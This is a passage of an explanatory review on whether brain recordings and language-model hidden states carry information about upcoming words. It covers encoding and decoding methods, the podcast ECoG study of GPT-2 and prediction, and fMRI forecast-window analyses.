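# Testing whether brains and language models represent upcoming words

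## What is claimed about upcoming words, and how it is measured

In the study of language comprehension, "prediction" is the idea that people prepare for words before they hear or read them. The older evidence for it comes from how people respond after they encounter a word. They read predictable words faster and skip them more often, and these words produce a smaller N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. *Theta oscillations mediate pre-activation of highly expected word initial phonemes* points out that these effects could arise either because the brain activated the word in advance or because it picked the right candidate faster once the sound or letters came in.

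More recent studies test whether brain activity recorded in the moments before a word contains information about that word. Researchers describe the words using lists of numbers from language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Some studies report such information up to eight words ahead. Others dispute what these early signals mean, because neighbouring words in natural language are correlated. Researchers have asked a similar question about whether a language model that is writing a sentence has already selected words it will write later.

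People can predict upcoming words when asked to. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, showed 50 people the transcript of a half-hour podcast through a ten-word window and had them type a guess at each next word. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". But a typing task can't show whether the brain does this unprompted when someone is just listening, so researchers need brain recordings to test that.

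### Recording a brain at the pace of speech

The podcast had 5,113 words, a little under three a second. The rate varies more in conversation, and *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* cites a range of 1.85 to 4.86 words a second for American speakers. At two to four words a second, a new word starts every quarter to half a second, so a method can distinguish a word from its neighbours only if it can separate events that close together.

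Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can't directly separate the brain's response to one word from its response to the next. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which occur when neurons in a patch of the brain work harder and fresh blood flows in, and it locates these changes to within a few millimetres. But the blood response peaks several seconds after the neural activity, and *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) gives a typical interval of 1.5 to 2 seconds between scans. Each scan therefore covers several words, and the blood is still responding to earlier ones.

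The electrical methods are much faster. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) say in *Linguistics and human brain* that electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) have millisecond resolution. EEG uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined electrical activity of large groups of neurons, but the skull smears the signal, so its source is uncertain by centimetres. MEG measures the weak magnetic fields that the same currents produce. The skull distorts these fields less, so MEG locates the source somewhat more precisely, but it barely detects currents that point straight out of the head.

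Electrocorticography (ECoG) has the best signal of the four. Surgeons lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, which gives millimetre precision in space and better than millisecond precision in time. They do this only for medical reasons, usually to locate where epileptic seizures start, so there are few participants, and the patient's medical needs determine where the electrodes go. Goldstein and colleagues had nine such patients listen to the podcast. At each electrode, they measured the signal's power between 70 and 200 cycles a second, a common estimate of how active nearby neurons are.

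ECoG and MEG record brain activity at a finer time resolution than these analyses use. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, averaged the ECoG signal over 200 milliseconds around each time point. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, used 100 milliseconds for MEG. A 200-millisecond window centred 50 milliseconds before a word begins includes the first 50 milliseconds of that word. A window this wide must be centred at least 100 milliseconds before the onset to fall entirely before it. Onset times are also estimates. For the podcast, software aligned the transcript with the audio and people corrected the result by hand.

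### Words as lists of numbers

To relate a recording to words, researchers need the words in numerical form. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A static embedding gives a word the same list every time, so "bank" has one list whether the sentence is about rivers or money. GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings, comes from counts of which words appear near each other in a very large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar lists. Lopopolo, Fedorenko and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* that this approach rests on the hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.

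A contextual embedding is taken from inside a language model and depends on the preceding words. Many of these studies use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but anyone can download it and inspect all its internal values.

GPT-2 first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words ("Sherlock" becomes three pieces). Each token starts out as a static list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version. At each layer the model updates a token's list by mixing in information from the tokens before it, never from those after it. The list at a given layer and token is a hidden state, and in the smallest GPT-2 it has 768 numbers. At the top of the stack the model compares the last token's hidden state, *h*, with a learned list *u* for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities:

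p(next token is *v*) = exp(*u*ᵥ · *h*) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ · *h*)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add to one. In the podcast, a man throws down some cookies "to try to entice the monkeys", and GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82 given the words before it.

When a language model is generating text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the listening studies, the researchers feed in the transcript of the podcast. The model still computes its probabilities, but they don't affect the text, because the next token comes from the transcript.

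The contextual embedding of a word is its hidden state at some chosen layer. It is a richer description of the word than GloVe's, but it is harder to interpret when timing matters. The hidden state for "cookies" already contains some information about the preceding words, "threw down some". If it matches brain activity from before "cookies" began, those earlier words may explain the match. For this reason, Schönmann and colleagues used only GloVe to compare predictable words with unpredictable ones.

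### From embeddings to signal, and back

An encoding model is a regression that predicts the recorded signal from embeddings. It is the standard tool, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that 22 of 25 recent studies relied on it.

Take one electrode and one lag, say 500 milliseconds before word onset. For every word *i* in the story there is an embedding *x*ᵢ and a signal *y*ᵢ, the activity at that electrode half a second before the word began. Ridge regression looks for the list of weights *w* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

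Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ · *w*)² + α Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

The left-hand sum is the ordinary squared error. The right-hand sum is a penalty on large weights, and α sets how heavy it is. If *X* is the table with one embedding per row, the solution is

*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + α*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is there because the regression has a great deal of freedom. With 768 numbers per word and about 4,600 words to learn from, many of those numbers correlated with each other, an unpenalised regression would fit a good deal of noise.

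For the same reason nobody should judge the weights on the words that produced them. Researchers apply them to words they kept out of the fitting, which gives predictions ŷᵢ = *x*ᵢ · *w*, and correlate the predictions with what the electrode recorded. With ȳ for the average of the recorded values and m for the average of the predictions, the correlation is

r = Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − m)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − m)² · Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − ȳ)² )

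This held-out correlation is called the brain score. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the signal and about 0 when they are unrelated to it.

Suppose an embedding had a single number, roughly how animal-like the word is: −1 for "stone", 0 for "tree", 1 for "dog". Suppose the electrode's activity for these words, relative to its average, was −3, 1 and 2. Then *X*ᵀ*X* is 2 and *X*ᵀ*y* is 5. Without a penalty the weight would be 5/2 = 2.5, and with α = 0.5 it is 5/2.5 = 2. Now take three held-out words, "brick" (−1), "fern" (0) and "horse" (1). The predictions are −2, 0 and 2. If the recorded values were 0, −1 and 1, the top of the fraction is 2, the bottom is √(8 × 2) = 4, and r = 0.5. (With one number per word the penalty only rescales the predictions, and correlation ignores scale, so 2.5 would have scored the same. With hundreds of numbers it changes the balance among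 the weights, and the score with it.)

Hong and colleagues did this at 160 electrodes and 161 lags, from two seconds before each word to two seconds after. They cut the podcast into ten continuous stretches, fitted on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this so that each stretch was the test set once. That comes to more than a quarter of a million regressions for one layer of one model. An above-chance score at a lag before the word begins is called pre-onset encoding.

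With fMRI, the same method needs adjusting because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, added up the embeddings of all the words within each 1.5-second scan and gave the regression six delayed copies of the result, reaching back as far as nine seconds. Their best brain score was a correlation of 0.23, or about 5% of the variance in the signal. They estimated that this was 60% of the highest correlation the noisy recordings allowed. Their stories ran at 2.54 words a second, so nine seconds of delays spans more than twenty words, and the analysis can't compare the moment before a word with the moment after. Instead, they added the embeddings of future words to that of the present word and tested whether the score went up.

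A good score supports a fairly modest conclusion. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, say that if features predict activity in a brain area, some of the information in those features is also present in that activity. The score doesn't show which information that is. In an example from their tutorial, people watched silent film clips in the scanner, and an encoding model built on labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted activity in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies. It also predicted activity in early visual areas and areas sensitive to motion. This didn't mean that those areas recognise objects. Certain things in films tend to move in certain ways, so the labels carried information about motion. Once the regression also included motion features, the labels predicted activity only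 in the category areas. Information is harder to separate in a language model's embeddings than in hand-made labels, because one layer mixes vocabulary, grammar, meaning and context. According to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), a high score shows that a linear regression can extract something relevant from the mixture, but not which components carry it.

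A decoding model predicts words from brain activity, the reverse of an encoding model. One version predicts the word's embedding and then looks for the nearest word. *An fMRI Dataset for Concept Representation with Semantic Feature Annotations* fitted a ridge regression from the 5,000 most informative voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) to word embeddings, then tested whether the predicted embedding was closer to the right word than to a random one. Guessing would be right half the time. Decoding pools electrodes or voxels, which helps when each carries only a little information, while encoding treats each one separately and so shows where the information is.

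Successfully decoding a word before it begins is open to the same doubt as pre-onset encoding. If the signal contains only "Sherlock", which the listener has just heard, a decoder trained on enough detective stories will output "Holmes". Schönmann and colleagues make this point about decoders generally, and add that more powerful decoders may make the problem worse because they can exploit subtler regularities.

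### Four different claims

"The brain represents upcoming words" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the next.

| Claim | Observation it requires |
|---|---|
| An analyst can guess the future word from the signal | Using only signal from before the word begins, a fitted model does better than chance on held-out words |
| The word's own representation is active early (pre-activation) | Activity before the word matches the pattern that the same word evokes once heard, and the words already heard do not explain the match |
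| The system holds an expectation in some other format | Activity before the word varies with what the context makes likely, beyond a mere trace of the words already heard; it need not match the pattern for the heard word |
| The system holds a plan that causes its later output | Changing the representation changes the later output, and also changes the words that lead up to it |

The weakest of these claims is that the upcoming word can be guessed. Pre-activation, an expectation or a plan would each make the word at least partly guessable, given a good enough recording, but in the "Sherlock" case it is guessable without any of them. Copeland and Payne (2026), in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, draw the underlying distinction in terms of reading. Predictability is a property of the text, measured by how well the context indicates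 the next word, whereas prediction is something the reader does. A text can be highly predictable to an analyst using a regression even when the reader isn't predicting the words.

Pre-activation requires more than information about a word before it begins. That information must also be in the same code the brain uses after the word begins. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour (2024) reports early signals in both MEG and ECoG that shared no stable code with activity after the word began. If this result holds up, it is evidence against pre-activation in those recordings, though the brain could still represent an expectation in another format.

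Such an expectation can be broader than a single word. *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions* describes an EEG experiment by Wang and colleagues with sentences that led readers to expect either a living thing or a lifeless one. Before the expected word appeared, activity patterns were more alike between two "living" sentences than between two "lifeless" ones. That looks like an expectation about a category, but whether to call it partial pre-activation depends on whether the same pattern returns when the word appears, so the line between expectation and pre-activation is not perfectly sharp. A language model's hidden states must support an expectation about the next token, because the model computes that token's probabilities from them, so only claims about tokens further ahead need testing.

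The claim about planning differs from the rest because it concerns what a representation does. A plan here means an internal representation of later output that helps cause that output and shapes what comes before it. Someone who says "take an umbrella" says "an" because "umbrella" is coming. A listener who has heard "an" can use it to narrow down the noun, and may well have "umbrella" in mind before hearing it. Brain recordings from both people might show a representation of "umbrella" before the word is spoken, but only the speaker's representation affects the sentence. The listener is predicting someone else's words, and hearing the next word corrects a wrong guess.

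*Prediction and Production of Simple Mathematical Equations* describes a model by Dell and Chang in which predicting the next word is akin to planning to say it. The model may be right about the mechanism, but a listener still can't alter the sentence by expecting it to go a certain way.

A language model can be in either position. GPT-2 is like the listener when it processes a transcript and like the speaker when it generates text, where each token it produces becomes part of what it has to continue. Even when it is generating text, its hidden states can contain information about a later word without that information being a plan. A model that has just written "Sherlock" will very probably write "Holmes" next, and an analyst could predict this from the hidden state for "Sherlock" or from the word itself. To find out whether an early representation helps to cause the later word, experimenters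 have to change that representation and let the model continue. They can seldom do anything so precise to a person, but in a model they can alter one hidden state, run the same opening text again and compare the outputs.

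## Predicting brain activity from a word not yet heard

Much of the argument over pre-onset encoding goes back to one set of brain recordings from nine epilepsy patients listening to a podcast story. Goldstein and colleagues used them to argue that a listener's brain, like GPT-2, predicts each next word before it arrives. They planned to use GPT-2's predictions as a stand-in for the listeners' expectations, so they first had to check whether people and GPT-2 make similar predictions.

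### People's guesses and GPT-2's

The researchers cut the story into six segments and recruited a different group of 50 people to guess every word in each segment, 300 people in all. Every group after the first listened to the story up to the start of its segment before typing its guesses. After each guess, the real word appeared and the ten-word window moved forward by one word.

The success rate averaged 28% but varied widely from word to word. For about 600 of the 5,113 words, more than 70% of the guesses were right. Around four in ten of these easy words were function words, such as "the" or "of", and about one in five were nouns.

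For each word, the researchers compared the share of people who guessed it with the probability GPT-2 gave it. The correlation rose from 0.46 when GPT-2 had only the last two words to 0.79 with about a hundred, where it levelled off. They also compared people's most common guess with GPT-2's top guess. Both were right on 27.6% of words and both wrong on 54.7%. Only the human guess was right on 9.2%, and only GPT-2's on 8.4%, so each was right on a little over a third of the words. The two guesses matched on 49.1% of words.

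That 0.79 is specific to this story and this model. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared three language models with a published collection of people's sentence completions and found a best correlation of 0.452, with the worst agreement for less likely words. Newer models won't necessarily do better, since large language models differ meaningfully from people in the words they produce, according to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026). *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that better word prediction at first brings a model closer to human data, and notes that a large model's memory may far exceed a person's. GPT-2's age may therefore not be much of a disadvantage here, because a model that predicted words far better than the listeners would be a worse guide to what they expected.

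### One regression per electrode and lag

Ten patients listened to the whole podcast and then answered questions to confirm that they had followed the story. The researchers did not ask them to predict anything. One patient was excluded because the recording contained too much epileptic activity.

The nine remaining patients had 1,339 electrodes in total, 1,106 of them on the left side of the brain, so the main analyses use that side. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) released the recordings to the public in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*. They list between 75 and 264 electrodes per patient, and one patient had none on the left. Goldstein and colleagues averaged their results over electrodes, and their error bars show variation between electrodes, not between patients.

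For the first analysis, they represented each word by a static GloVe embedding of 50 numbers. They had about 4,800 words to learn from and only 50 weights to fit, so they could use ordinary regression, with no penalty on large weights. They fitted one regression per electrode and lag, at 161 lags spaced 25 milliseconds apart, the same lags that Hong and colleagues used later. Each time, they held out a random tenth of the words rather than a continuous stretch of the story.

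Next they identified which electrodes responded to words. Testing 161 lags at one electrode gives 161 chances of a high score by luck, so the usual threshold for a single test would let in too many electrodes. They scrambled each electrode's signal in a way that kept its natural smoothness over time but destroyed its link to the words, then reran the whole analysis and recorded the highest score at any lag, repeating this 5,000 times. An electrode counted only if its real best score was unusually high compared with the best scores from scrambled signals. On the left side, 160 electrodes passed, in early auditory areas, motor cortex and language areas.

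Averaged over those 160 electrodes, the brain score peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, while the listener was hearing it. But it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began, which at the podcast's pace is a little more than two words earlier.

Blurring in the processed recording can't explain why a word predicts brain activity 800 milliseconds before the word begins. Measuring the power of a fast signal mixes in up to 93 milliseconds of later activity, which the researchers confirmed by passing a single artificial spike through their processing. Averaging over 200 milliseconds adds another 100 milliseconds. The sound of the word could therefore affect scores only up to about 193 milliseconds before it begins.

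### Checking for traces of earlier words

Brain activity that reflects the words already heard can be enough to guess the next one, just as hearing "Sherlock" is enough to guess "Holmes". Goldstein and colleagues ran several checks for this problem and for simpler mistakes.

As a control, they shuffled the GloVe embeddings so that each occurrence of a word got some other word's embedding. The score was about zero at every lag, so the procedure does not produce positive scores by itself.

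They then replaced GloVe with arbitrary vectors, giving each word 50 random numbers between −1 and 1 that stayed the same every time the word came up. Related words have similar GloVe vectors, so the vector for "monkeys" might partly describe a related word just before it. Arbitrary vectors have no such similarities, but they can still work in an encoding model because words recur. If "the" has the same vector each time, the regression can learn what the signal usually looks like half a second before "the". Encoding before onset was still significant with arbitrary vectors, though weaker than with GloVe.

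GloVe's advantage depends on each word having its own list, and so on the relations between words that GloVe captures. To test this, the researchers consistently gave each word the GloVe list of a different word, so that every "David" got the list for "court". Scores fell, which would not have happened if the advantage came only from the lists being spread out in a way that suits regression.

Even with arbitrary vectors, a regression can learn word pairs that recur in the story. The researchers therefore removed every pair that occurred more than once and reran the analysis with these vectors. Encoding before word onset remained significant.

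For GloVe they took out the previous word's contribution directly. Let *x*ᵢ be the embedding of the current word and *x*ᵢ₋₁ that of the word before. The part of *x*ᵢ that points in the same direction as *x*ᵢ₋₁ is its projection, and they subtracted it:

*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [(*x*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ₋₁) / (*x*ᵢ₋₁ · *x*ᵢ₋₁)] *x*ᵢ₋₁

If each word is represented by two numbers, with (1, 0) for the previous word and (0.6, 0.8) for the current one, the projection is (0.6, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8). Multiplying this new list by the previous word's list entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. The new lists, too, predicted brain activity before word onset.

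In their last check, Goldstein and colleagues compared two encoding models built on arbitrary vectors. One used only the previous word's vector, and the other used the previous and current words' vectors side by side. The larger model predicted the signal before word onset significantly better. Adding the current word's vector would not have helped if that signal contained only information about the previous word, so they concluded that it also carried information about the coming word.

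The result passed all of these sensible checks. But each check alters the embeddings or the choice of words, so the relations between words remain in the recorded signal. This is why Schönmann and colleagues could later find encoding before word onset in the podcast's sound, even with the repeated pairs removed.

### When GPT-2 guessed wrong

The most persuasive analysis concerns words that GPT-2 failed to predict. After "our story begins deep in the", its top prediction was "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". If listeners were expecting "ocean", their brain activity should have matched "ocean" before the next word began and "rainforest" once they had heard it. There is no obvious reason why a regression that merely exploits links between the story's words would favour "ocean", since it wasn't the next word.

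The researchers counted a word as correctly predicted if it was among GPT-2's five likeliest words. That gave 2,886 correctly predicted words, about 62%, and 1,762 wrongly predicted ones. They then fitted encoding models with three sets of GloVe embeddings:

- the correctly predicted words
- the words GPT-2 had guessed where it was wrong
- the words the patients actually heard in those same places

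Before word onset, encoding was high for both correctly predicted words and wrong guesses. After onset, it followed the words the patients heard. About 400 milliseconds after onset, encoding was stronger for surprising words than for predicted ones.

The researchers got similar results when they used guesses from the typing test instead of GPT-2's. They also repeated the analysis with a stricter definition that counted only the most likely word as correct. They argue that the wrong guesses "unequivocally" separate prediction before a word is heard from comprehension afterward.

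This answers the objection that the analysis only detects which words happen to follow each other in this story. But "unequivocally" is too strong, because GPT-2 computes its prediction from the words the listener has just heard, so brain activity that reflects only those words could also match the prediction.

Splitting the words this way also showed that encoding before onset is stronger for words that the context makes predictable. Schönmann and colleagues call this result and the encoding before onset itself the "hallmarks of prediction".

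The second hallmark matters because encoding before a word's onset could have many causes, but at first it seems that only prediction would make this encoding depend on how predictable the word is. If listeners activate a word in advance, they should do so more strongly when they have good reason to expect it. Schönmann and colleagues also found both hallmarks in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, so neither is specific to this podcast or to recordings from electrodes on the brain.

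### Confidence before the word and surprise after it

Goldstein and colleagues used encoding models to test what information the signal contained, and they also measured how strong it was. At the same 160 electrodes, average activity was higher before word onset for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly, and higher 400 milliseconds after onset for words it had predicted incorrectly.

They related this to two quantities computed from GPT-2's probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain GPT-2 is before the word arrives:

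H = −Σᵥ p(*v*) log p(*v*)

The sum runs over every word *v* in the vocabulary. If only two words are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47 bits. Surprise depends on the word that actually comes, and equals −log p(that word). The surprise is 0.29 bits for "monkeys", which has a probability of 0.82, and would be 6.6 bits for a word with a probability of 0.01.

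Surprising words tend to follow uncertain moments, so the researchers measured how uncertainty and surprise each related to brain activity while holding the other constant. Before a word's onset, activity was higher when GPT-2's predictions were more confident. After onset, activity rose with surprise, and this relation peaked at around 400 milliseconds, which is also when the N400 occurs.

The finding about surprise agrees with a good deal of earlier work. The finding about confidence is newer and more relevant here, because it concerns the time before the word. However, it doesn't involve any word's embedding. It shows that activity varies with how much the context narrows down the next word, which could happen without the brain representing any particular word.

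### What contextual embeddings add

When the researchers replaced GloVe with embeddings from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, scores improved, especially before word onset. On the left side, 208 electrodes passed the test, including 71 that had failed it with GloVe. These 71 were mainly in higher language areas, which combine information over longer stretches of speech. Goldstein and colleagues report that scores at the original 160 electrodes improved as early as four seconds before onset, although their methods describe lags of only up to two seconds.

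Although four seconds spans more than ten words, this result is not safe evidence that the brain predicts ten words ahead, because of how the researchers built the contextual embeddings. For each word, they used GPT-2's final hidden state at the token just before it, from which GPT-2 predicts the word. The embedding for "monkeys" therefore comes from "the" and everything earlier. It contains information about those earlier words as well as an expectation about the next word, and the patient was hearing some of those earlier words four seconds before "monkeys".

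Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that both factors could be responsible, and they tried to measure how much the context contributes. They used the 165 words that occurred at least five times, for a total of 3,279 occurrences. When they averaged each word's embeddings over all its occurrences, so that every "monkey" had the same embedding, the score fell to the level of GloVe. The score also fell substantially when they swapped embeddings between occurrences, so that the "monkey" in one sentence got the embedding from another. The gain over GloVe therefore came from the particular context of each occurrence.

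The researchers also tested a simpler representation of the context. They joined the GloVe embeddings of the ten preceding words into one long list, then reduced both this list and the GPT-2 embeddings to 50 numbers to make the comparison fair. The joined list predicted activity before onset better than the GloVe embedding of the current word alone, but worse than GPT-2. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-2 did better partly because of its expectation about the next word, or only because it summarises ten words better than a compressed list of them does.

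### Decoding the coming word

The researchers also trained a decoding model to predict the word's embedding from 625 milliseconds of activity at each electrode, divided into ten steps. The model was a convolutional neural network, which learns patterns across neighbouring points in time and space. They scored every word in the dataset by how close its embedding was to the model's output. They used only words with at least five repetitions, which made up about 69% of the story. To avoid biasing the test, they chose the electrodes again for each round without using the test words.

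They report accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve). For the word "monkey", for example, each test moment gets a score for how well the decoder's output matches "monkey". The AUC is the chance that a moment when the word was "monkey" scores higher than a moment when it was something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The average AUC peaked at 0.74 with GPT-2 embeddings and was 0.68 at the same lag with GloVe or arbitrary embeddings. An AUC of 0.74 means that the right moment got the higher score in about three comparisons out of four, not that the decoder named 74% of the words. The peak isn't a measure of prediction, because it came at a lag of 150 milliseconds after word onset, with a window running from 162.5 milliseconds before onset to 462.5 after. The patient was already hearing the word during about three quarters of that window.

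A window of this width falls entirely before the word only if its centre is at least 312.5 milliseconds before onset. With GPT-2 embeddings, the decoder's accuracy began to rise above chance about a second before onset, when the window ended some 690 milliseconds before the word began, and it grew steadily from there. More than two seconds from onset, accuracy fell to chance with every kind of embedding.

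The decoding result adds to the encoding result mainly by showing how much information many electrodes carry together. Like the encoding result, it could reflect traces of earlier words.

### The conclusion that the brain constantly predicts

Goldstein and colleagues concluded that people and GPT-2 share three principles: both predict the next word before it begins, compare the prediction with the word that arrives, and represent words in a way that depends on context. They expect the brain to carry out these principles in a different way from GPT-2, which processes many words in parallel, something they consider biologically unrealistic.

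They argue for prediction because it accounts for the early encoding, its match with GPT-2's wrong guesses, and the effects of confidence and surprise, though any one of these results might have another explanation.

The word "constantly" is based on the experimental setting. Earlier experiments often used sentences written to make the final word highly predictable, which might encourage people to guess. Here the patients heard ordinary speech with no instructions, and the analysis included nearly every word. This is good evidence that whatever produces the signal happens spontaneously. The evidence that it happens all the time is weaker, because each score is a correlation over thousands of words, and listeners who predicted only some of them could still produce an average above chance.

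The conclusion has been influential. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, a later paper, lists spontaneous next-word prediction among the principles that researchers have begun to find in the brain. Azizpour again found encoding before word onset in the same recordings, but disputes that it shows pre-activation. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, gives the rival explanation that the apparent encoding of future words may come from the statistical structure of language and not from any prediction by the brain.

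## Estimating how many words ahead the cortex predicts

Goldstein and colleagues tested whether listeners predict the next word, and Caucheteux and colleagues wanted to know how much further ahead they predict. They started from predictive coding, the theory that each level of the brain continually predicts its input and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. On this view, higher levels should predict further ahead and in more abstract terms. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token, so its hidden states might lack the brain's longer-range predictions, and adding information about later words might make up for this.

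They tested this on Narratives, a public collection of fMRI recordings. After dropping noisy recordings, they had 304 people and 27 spoken stories, each 7 to 56 minutes long. People listened for 26 minutes on average.

### The forecast score

Caucheteux and colleagues first computed an ordinary brain score. For each word in a story, they took GPT-2's hidden state at layer 8 of 12, because earlier work had found that this layer predicts brain activity best. They used principal component analysis to reduce the state's 768 numbers to 20, which give the word's position along the 20 directions in which the hidden states vary most. They then fitted the usual regression at each voxel to get its score.

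Next, they added a "forecast window" to the regression, containing the hidden states of seven consecutive words. The distance *d* is the number of words from the present word to the last word of the window. If the present word is "door" in the sentence "She opened the door and saw that the old dog was asleep", the window at distance 8 is "saw that the old dog was asleep", which covers words 2 to 8 ahead and skips "and". At distance 10, it would cover words 4 to 10 ahead.

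They reduced the window to 20 numbers as well, joined these to the 20 for the present word, and fitted the regression again. The forecast score is the difference between the two brain scores:

F(*d*) = R(PCA(*X*) ⊕ PCA(*X̃*⁽ᵈ⁾)) − R(PCA(*X*))

*X* stands for the hidden states of the present words, *X̃*⁽ᵈ⁾ for the windows at distance *d*, R for the brain score, and ⊕ for joining two lists end to end. If a voxel's brain score is 0.10 without the window and 0.12 with it, its forecast score is 0.02.

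They repeated this for every distance from −10 to 30. At distance 0, the window contains the current word and the six before it. At negative distances, it contains only earlier words. If later words added nothing, the curve would be flat.

The curve peaked at 8 words, which is 3.15 seconds at the stories' average pace, or about two scans. Adding the window raised the brain score by 23% (±9% across listeners). This is a relative gain, unrelated to the study's top brain score of 0.23. It would raise a voxel's score from 0.10 to about 0.12, and the share of the signal's variance that the regression explains from 1% to 1.5%. That is a large improvement for this kind of analysis, though most of the signal remains unexplained.

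### Why the peak falls near eight words

The figure of eight words ahead depends partly on how one measures distance. In *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data*, Yin, Ye and Li (2024) measured to the first word of the window instead of the last, which would give Caucheteux and colleagues' best window a distance of 2. For every window length Yin and colleagues tried, the gain rose with distance and then fell, and windows of four to six words typically did best. But they represented the present with only the first word of each scan, so many of their "future" words were ones the listener heard during that same scan.

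The window's width also affects where the peak falls. Suppose the next word adds the most to the regression, each later word adds slightly less, and past words add nothing because the regression already includes them. At distance 3, a seven-word window contains three future words and four present or past ones. Each step forward replaces one of those four with a future word, until all seven are future words at distance 7. After that, each step replaces a nearer word with a more distant one, and the gain falls. The curve would therefore peak at 7 even though the next word matters most. The real peak could easily come a little later, because about three times in four the next word falls in the same 1.5-second scan as the present one, so the regression already includes it without the window.

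Caucheteux and colleagues also used a window that started at the next word and grew, which avoids this problem. *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the gain was again greatest at about eight words (7.9 ± 0.5). But all the words in a growing window share the same small set of numbers, so at some point including another word loses more detail than it adds. The later version reports that every future word up to the tenth contributed significantly. Eight words is therefore the length at which this regression works best, and the data don't show that anticipation stops there.

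### Replacing the real future with GPT-2's guesses

A regression can score higher simply because it has more inputs, so Caucheteux and colleagues also tried filling the window with words picked at random from all the stories, and the gain disappeared.

In their most informative control, Caucheteux and colleagues gave GPT-2 the story up to the present word and had it generate a continuation, in one version always choosing the most likely token and in another sampling among likely ones. They then put the hidden states of the generated words into the window. The brain score still improved, but by less than with the words the narrator went on to say. They took the smaller improvement as confirmation that GPT-2 predicts upcoming words imperfectly.

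The first result to explain is that invented words help at all. GPT-2 produced them from the words the listener had already heard, so the gain can't come from hearing later words. It could mean that the listener's brain and GPT-2 make similar predictions. The researchers also raise the possibility that the window represents the earlier words in a way that helps the regression. The hidden state of an invented word depends on everything before it, including the real story, so the window gives the regression information about the earlier context a second time.

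The second result, the advantage of the real words, is harder to explain by prediction, because a brain can forecast only what the context supports. If a language model captured perfectly how stories continue, its sampled continuation would be just as likely as the real one, given the story so far. Neither should then be better, on average, at predicting brain activity that depends only on the words so far. If the real words do better, either listeners forecast better than GPT-2 does, or the recorded signal contains responses to the real words themselves.

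Listeners may well predict upcoming words better than GPT-2 does. They hear the narrator's intonation, which the transcript leaves out, and GPT-2 tends to write bland or repetitive text when it continues a passage by itself. But in Goldstein and colleagues' typing test, people's most common guess was correct about as often as the top guess of a larger GPT-2. That test covered only the next word, and people might have a greater advantage over longer stretches. Using continuations from a much stronger language model would help settle this. If GPT-2's weakness causes the gap, those continuations should close most of it.

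The other explanation follows from how slowly blood flow responds. Consider a scan taken 30 seconds into a story. To allow for the delay, the regression uses words from several earlier moments, including those spoken at around 24 seconds. The window attached to those words covers roughly 24.8 to 27.2 seconds. The words in the window come after second 24, but the listener had heard all of them before the scan, and the blood was already responding to them. The regression without the window also includes them, at a shorter delay, but only in a compressed form that adds up several words at a time. The window could therefore improve the score by describing the same words a second time, even without any prediction.

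The fMRI result is therefore weak evidence about timing. Researchers looked for the same gain in the faster MEG and ECoG recordings and did not find it.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, give a more general reason for caution. They compared 97 sets of numerical descriptions of words, taken from many language programs. The sets that predicted fMRI activity well also tended to reproduce the internal states of an English-to-German translation program well, with a correlation of 0.78. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so their brains were presumably not translating. Information useful for one linguistic purpose is often useful for others, and Antonello and Huth argue that future words might likewise improve a regression's predictions even if the brain does not predict those words.

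### Training GPT-2 on a distant target

Another experiment needed no future words in the regression. Caucheteux and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia to predict both the next token, as usual, and the layer 8 hidden state that the original GPT-2 computes for the word eight places ahead. For the second objective, the model had to match its prediction to the right hidden state among 2,000 wrong ones. They also trained a comparison model further on next-token prediction alone.

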